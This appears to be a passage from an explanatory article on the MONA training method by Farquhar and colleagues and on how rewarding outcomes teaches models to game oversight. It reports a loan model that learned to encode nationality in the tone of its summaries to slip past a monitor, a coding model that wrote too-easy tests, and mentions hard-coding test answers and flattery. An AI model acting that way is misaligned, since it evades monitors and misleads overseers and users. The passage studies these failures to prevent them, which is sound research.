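Shopping is an unusually easy case, though, because the researchers knew each product's features and could reveal the outcome at once. To judge the plan for moving a hospital's records, a simulation would have to predict whether the move would fail in month nine. The feedback must also come late enough. At the US Air Force Academy, students' calculus results were an early outcome of the teaching, but they were a poor guide to how much a professor had helped with later courses. Feedback given after an outcome stops rewarding false promises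 that the outcome exposes, but it still rewards work whose flaws show up later.

### Approving each step in advance

Rewarding outcomes carries another risk when a model takes several steps, because it may learn to use an early step to improve how a later one scores. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the training signal for a step is

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, replaces the second term:

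reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be.

The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The optimization is short-sighted because later rewards don't count, and the overseer supplies the foresight.

One of their experiments shows how a surface cue can carry a hidden message. A model first rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

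Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through tone. When it summarised applications from two teachers with the same income and expenses, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and wrote that the English applicant's "extremely low margin needs careful consideration". The monitor found almost nothing to penalise, yet changing the nationality in the original application changed the decisions. Under MONA, the reward for a summary did not depend on the later decision, so training gave the model no incentive to slant it. The decisions were as good as they could be without using nationality, and they stayed the same when the nationality was changed.

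MONA also helped in the programming task, where ordinary training had taught the model to write tests that were too easy. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the ones the researchers had held back. Both models received the same rewards for each step, so the improvement required no extra supervision.

The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of a model make the decision and rewarded the summary based on the result, and the slanted summaries came back. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think that for very capable future systems, forecasts are safer than the kind of hindsight feedback Liang and colleagues use. The two sets of results are compatible because the shopping chatbot's false claims worked within a single conversation, where hindsight could expose them, while the loan model's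 strategy relied on one step to set up another.

MONA doesn't stop a model from misleading the overseer within a single step. A programming model could still write code that recognises the expected test inputs and prints the right answers without solving the problem, and a chatbot could still flatter a user. The researchers advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They also expect MONA to reduce performance, because the model won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought it was better to try monitoring for reward hacking first.

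Training then depends entirely on the overseer's forecast. If a plain step is worth 7 points to a project and a polished one is worth 5, an overseer who adds 3 points for polish will forecast 8 for the polished step, so training will favour it. Farquhar and colleagues allow the model to explain why its step is a good idea, but warn that this can make misleading single steps more likely. An explanation gives the overseer something to check, but its polish can also inflate the forecast.

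Overseers could forecast more carefully during training, when they have time. Farquhar and colleagues suggest commissioning a research project or setting up a prediction market in which traders bet on how useful a step will be. But better forecasters might predict a step's score instead of its usefulness. Traders who noticed the slanted tone in a loan summary could correctly bet that it would lead to a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing that the tone was the reason.
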